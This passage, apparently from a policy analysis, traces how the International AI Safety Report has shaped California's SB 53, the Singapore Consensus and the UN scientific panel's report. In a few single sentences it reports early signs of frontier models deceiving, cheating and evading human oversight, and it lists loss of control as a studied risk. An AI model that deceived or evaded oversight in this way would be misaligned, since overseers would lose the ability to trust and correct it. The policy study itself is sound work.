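According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, Kapoor led a section on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Kapoor argued that these models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Bengio and his co-writers reported in 2025 that broad agreement on this approach had emerged since the interim report.

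Studies have found different levels of marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Early studies found that people with a 2023 chatbot were about as likely to obtain information on biological weapons as people with only an internet connection. But other studies found that the open release of image generators had led to much more sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults. The writers also cautioned that a long series of small marginal risks could add up to an unacceptable one.

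The prominence of marginal risk in the Report is better evidence of the sceptics' role than their names on a list, since taking part did not imply agreement, especially given the Report's disclaimer. The sceptics helped decide how the Report would measure danger in an ongoing policy debate.

### Too slow, and too careful?

People who worry about severe AI risks have often defended the Report against governments that ignored it, as Wildeford did after the Paris summit. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, summarised the 2025 edition in a 41-slide talk, *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*. Knott noted that the Report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris and added, "As we saw, that didn't happen!" These people are too few to represent the whole AI safety community, and they were criticising the summit more than judging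 the Report's text.

The people who run the Report criticized its speed most bluntly. When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl launched the first Key Update in October 2025, they listed what had changed since January. The best systems' scores had risen from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across more than 100 subjects, and from 10% to 25% on a set of research-level mathematics problems. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the systems could complete in half of attempts had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

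The first two Key Updates dealt with this by each covering only part of the Report's subject, so the writers did not have to revise everything at once. This approach works well for test scores, which researchers can measure soon after a model comes out. It helps less with effects on jobs or productivity, which, as Bengio and colleagues admit, take time to appear and more time to study.

The updates also help only if they continue. Apparently none has appeared since the February 2026 edition, so readers spent most of the year relying on an annual report again.

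Whether the text is too cautious depends partly on which measure a reader prefers. The October article gives over two hours for coding tasks, and the 2026 edition, four months later, gives about half an hour. The figures differ because the longer one is for tasks that the systems complete half the time, and the shorter one is for tasks that they complete reliably. An employer deciding what to delegate would want the shorter figure, while someone worried about where capabilities are heading might learn more from the longer one.

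Bengio gives stronger warnings in interviews than the Report does. He told the AI policy publication Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and mentioned early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. He also said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown much faster than the ability to detect and block them. Asked whether researchers would solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions in time, he said that he did not know, and made clear that he was answering as a researcher and not as the Report's chair. Bengio can speak freely as a researcher while the Report stays measured, but journalists do not always distinguish between the two roles.

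In the same interview, Bengio worried that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians in power. The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, but the 2026 edition has none under that heading.

Calls to look beyond catastrophes have also come from people involved in the Report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a panel on the newly released report, at which a speaker named as Alondra, presumably the senior adviser Alondra Nelson, asked for more attention to systemic risks. The speaker's examples were manipulation, loss of autonomy, anxiety about jobs and weaker social cohesion, which together could threaten democracy. The 2026 Report does have separate sections on manipulation, jobs and autonomy.

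### Companies as reviewers and as sources

Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The number rose to 18 in 2026, with OpenAI among the new reviewers. Zhipu, the only Chinese company to review the 2025 edition, did not review the 2026 edition, and neither did any other Chinese company, even though China still had a seat on the panel.

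Bengio thanked the industry and civil society reviewers of the 2025 edition for making it more comprehensive. Being listed as a reviewer does not show that a company approves of the Report, and the acknowledgements do not record what any reviewer asked for. Bengio seems to have been stricter about advisers, since he lists Pascale Fung as having served only until she took a role at Meta.

Even if companies tried to soften the 2026 text, it still contains plenty that they might dislike. Bengio and colleagues write that firms which invest heavily in safety may lose ground to less careful competitors. They find only limited evidence that current risk management works in practice, and no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Without the earlier drafts, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the wording was once harsher.

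Companies probably influence the Report more as sources than as reviewers. The 2026 writers put an asterisk next to any reference that an AI company published or that mostly company employees wrote. Eighteen of the first 20 references have one, largely because the writers introduce each model by citing its maker's own documents. The asterisks are a useful warning, but the writers still have no other sources to consult. Pouget and colleagues had pointed out this problem in 2024, and more reviewing cannot fix it.

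Companies' views of the Report are much less clear. Anthropic's complaint about Paris, for instance, was about the summit rather than the Report. The spread of company safety frameworks does not show that developers were following the Report, because several had published such documents since 2023, and 16 promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, eight months before the first full edition. The 2026 edition cites the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and others to compare them, but that does not show that the companies used the Report. A citation of the Report in a company's own framework would show that its staff had read it. To show influence, the company would have to connect a particular threshold or safeguard to one of the Report's findings.

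## Where policy documents and legislative debates have used the Report

Governments cite the Report for different reasons, and some citations are much better evidence of influence than others. A policy writer can borrow a definition from the Report, cite it to support a factual claim, cite it to argue for a measure, or just acknowledge that it exists. Borrowing a definition may save the writer work without affecting the policy. Citing the Report to argue for a measure is the best evidence of the four, although the writer may have wanted the measure anyway.

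The Australian Department of Industry's page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues is mostly an acknowledgement. The department briefly summarises the findings, names Liming Zhu of CSIRO as Australia's panel member and lists four Australian organisations that contributed. It ends with the uncontroversial point that uncertainty about AI's progress up to 2030 "highlights a further need" for "appropriate risk management practices". The department does not say which practices it means or promise any of its own.

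Documents from California, Singapore and the UN make heavier use of the Report. They show what policymakers take from it, but there are too few of them to show how often policymakers cite it.

### The California report and SB 53

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models adopt safety protocols before training them. Newsom agreed that the state should act but wanted any rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to advise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out the group's advice the following June.

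The state legislature then passed SB 53, a narrower bill, which became law on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and every developer of a frontier model to report serious safety incidents to the state. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the bill to legislators in *SB 53* (2025), less than three weeks before it became law.

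The three documents differ in what they take from the 2025 edition:

| Kind of use | California report | Committee analysis | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AGI, in the same words | None |
| Factual claims | What AI can and cannot do, three kinds of risk, how far experts disagree | AI agents, growth in computing power, three kinds of risk, cyberattacks, loss of control | None credited, though one finding lists similar risks |
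| Argument for a measure | The "evidence dilemma", as a reason to gather more evidence | The "evidence dilemma", as background only | None |

The Report's definition of AGI matters less than the other material these documents take from it. The California report and the committee analysis both describe AGI as a possible future AI that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". The California report uses the definition to introduce one uncertainty among many, and none of its eight policy principles depends on it. SB 53 does not define AGI.

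The California Report on Frontier AI Policy takes most of its description of AI from the 2025 edition, which it says it "build[s] directly upon." It repeats the findings that models could help with small and medium-sized programming tasks and solve graduate-level textbook problems, but could not carry out projects lasting several days. It also repeats that experts expected anything from slow to extremely rapid progress.

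This account was already going out of date, because work on the Report had ended in December 2024. The California report therefore added newer evidence, much of it from companies' own documents. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The strongest evidence of the Report's influence is the use of its evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting for firmer evidence. Bommasani and colleagues quote the Report's account of the dilemma in full and write that the gaps in the evidence "motivate our exploration" of three measures: making companies publish more, giving outside researchers access to models, and collecting reports of harm after release. This is a sensible response to the dilemma, since such measures produce evidence and probably impose little burden if the risks turn out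 to be small.

The California report draws on the Report for the problem but not for the solution. The Report could not recommend policies, so the California report cites other work for the idea of policies that generate evidence. It also says policymakers should centre their decisions on marginal risk, the standard that Kapoor had favoured for open models. It credits three other sources for this standard, although the Report's 2025 edition discusses it too.

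The California writers are also hard to treat as independent users of the Report. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, and Deborah Raji, a member of the writing group, had both worked on the 2025 edition. The other lead writer, Scott Singer, later helped write the 2026 edition. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, both reviewed a draft of the California report.

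People who had just spent months summarising the evidence for the Report would naturally cite it when advising California, and they might have given much the same advice if it had never existed. Their involvement in both was still a way for the Report's contents to reach California, but it makes the text's influence hard to separate from their own. A citation by state officials with no connection to the Report would be stronger evidence that the text itself had persuaded someone.

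### How much of this reached the law

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the legislature names the California working group and its report in its findings, but not the International AI Safety Report. In one finding, however, it warns of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Malicious use and malfunctions are two of the 2025 edition's three categories of risk, and the examples appear in the same order in the California report's summary of that edition. The drafters may well have taken the wording from that summary, but the examples are common enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

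SB 53 borrows most clearly from the California report's advice on marginal risk. Under the law, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that a model provides but that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form. Committee staff link the bill's definition of catastrophic risk to that advice, for which the California report cited work other than the International AI Safety Report. At most, then, the International AI Safety Report influenced the law indirectly, by contributing to the California report's description of the problem.

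The committee analysis is different because its staff cite the Report directly, by page number. They use its projection that developers would train some models with about 100 times as much computing power by 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. They also cite it on cyberattacks and early signs that models can evade human oversight. They repeat the common mistake of saying that its nearly 100 experts came from 30 countries.

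These citations all fall in the background part of the analysis, where legislators could read the Report's account of the risks more or less first-hand. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cite the California report instead when they give reasons for the bill's own provisions, such as incident reporting and published safety frameworks. The analysis is unlikely to have changed many votes, since the Senate had already passed a version of the bill 37–0 and the committee had approved one 10–0.

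Even the California report influenced SB 53 only in part. Staff first write that the bill "seeks to implement" the report's recommendations, and later, more accurately, that it incorporates some of them. The report had called outside evaluation of models a key tool for transparency, but by September legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

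### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of priorities for AI safety research that came out of an international meeting in Singapore in April 2025. After a second meeting in May 2026, Casper and Mindermann (2026) worked with more than 100 contributors to update the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They call it an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report, which sets out what researchers know.

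The Consensus can therefore be more direct than the Report. It also describes itself as a scientific document rather than a policy one, but it tells governments and other funders where research is most urgent. On biological weapons, for example, it calls for shared filters that keep dangerous material out of training data, and better screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA. On mental health, it calls for developers to test a model's effects in real-world trials and release it gradually, as in clinical trials. In 2026 it added a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

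Calling the Consensus a complement shows that its writers planned around the Report, but not which of the Report's findings, if any, led to a particular priority. The two projects also share people, as in California. Bengio sits on the Consensus's steering committee, Kwan Yee Ng helped coordinate its writing and also wrote for the Report's 2026 edition, and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of that edition, contributed to the Consensus.

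No Chinese company took part in the review of the Report's 2026 edition, which was done purely in writing, but employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the Consensus, alongside people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They contributed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

The meetings also resemble the consensus process that Bommasani wanted NeurIPS to run. But research priorities are fairly easy to agree on, because two experts can both want better tests for deceptive models while disagreeing about how dangerous such models are.

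### The UN Scientific Panel

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 experts in February 2026, and Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. It first met in March and finished its preliminary report by 1 July, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva the following week.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites the Report's 2026 edition at least seven times and the first Key Update once. Most of these citations support factual claims. For example, the panel cites the 2026 edition for AI's gold-medal results in the International Mathematical Olympiad and for the finding that existing ways of governing AI are fragmented and insufficient. It also cites the edition when defining alignment concerns as those that arise when an AI system's behaviour diverges from human goals and values.

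In one citation of the Report, the panel comes close to arguing for a policy measure. It writes that without rigorous independent testing, like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel is unlikely to go much further, because the General Assembly has barred it from prescribing policy.

The panel took most of its newest evidence from sources other than the Report. It took test scores from the research group Epoch AI, and its account of AI's hacking abilities draws on documents that Anthropic and Mozilla published in April and May 2026. By then the Report's February edition was too old to help, a problem the California writers had also faced a year earlier.

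The panel also borrowed the evidence dilemma and changed it slightly. In the Report, a government can err by acting too early or too late. The panel's executive summary mainly keeps the danger of waiting: "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Read alone, that sentence makes a stronger case for acting now than the Report does.

The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's members, though none of them has to agree with every point. The disclaimer in the International AI Safety Report has no such statement about its contributors, so a finding gains an endorsement when the panel adopts it. Two of the panel's members are American and two are Chinese, although all 40 serve in a personal capacity. A finding that appears in both documents therefore has broad support from scientists from both countries, which is useful now that the US government no longer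 backs the Report. The panel's agreement is not a fully independent check, because Bengio leads both projects.

### Who covers what, and where the Report belongs

Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition partly on the grounds that the UN panel would cover the subjects it left out, and to some extent the panel has. The UN report discusses three of the four dropped subjects, bias, privacy and the environment, but seems to mention copyright only in passing. It also assesses benefits, which the Report does not, and covers specialised systems as well as general-purpose ones. One of its examples is an AI tool that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

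However, the panel also covers frontier risks. It names general-purpose AI as its main topic and discusses loss of control, deceptive models and AI-assisted hacking, all of which are central to the Report's 2026 edition. In explaining what makes its work distinctive, the panel describes other expert assessments as valuable but limited by geography, sector or "lack of continuity". It does not mention the Report there or propose a division of labour.

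The UN panel and the Report could easily both leave out military uses of AI. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel limits it to non-military matters, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the 2025 edition of the Report did not address lethal autonomous weapons.

The published plans of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI do not include taking over from the UK as the Report's permanent host. The panel has its own secretariat at the UN and intends to write short briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks" from member states, so they could still ask it to host the Report.

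Moving the Report to the UN would give it a more international host, which the Carnegie and Oxford Martin workshop wanted in 2024, but would probably leave the Chair with less freedom. Bengio can now choose the Report's writers, whereas the General Assembly appoints the UN panel's members. Coordination between the two projects currently seems to depend largely on Bengio, and a successor at either one might divide the work differently.
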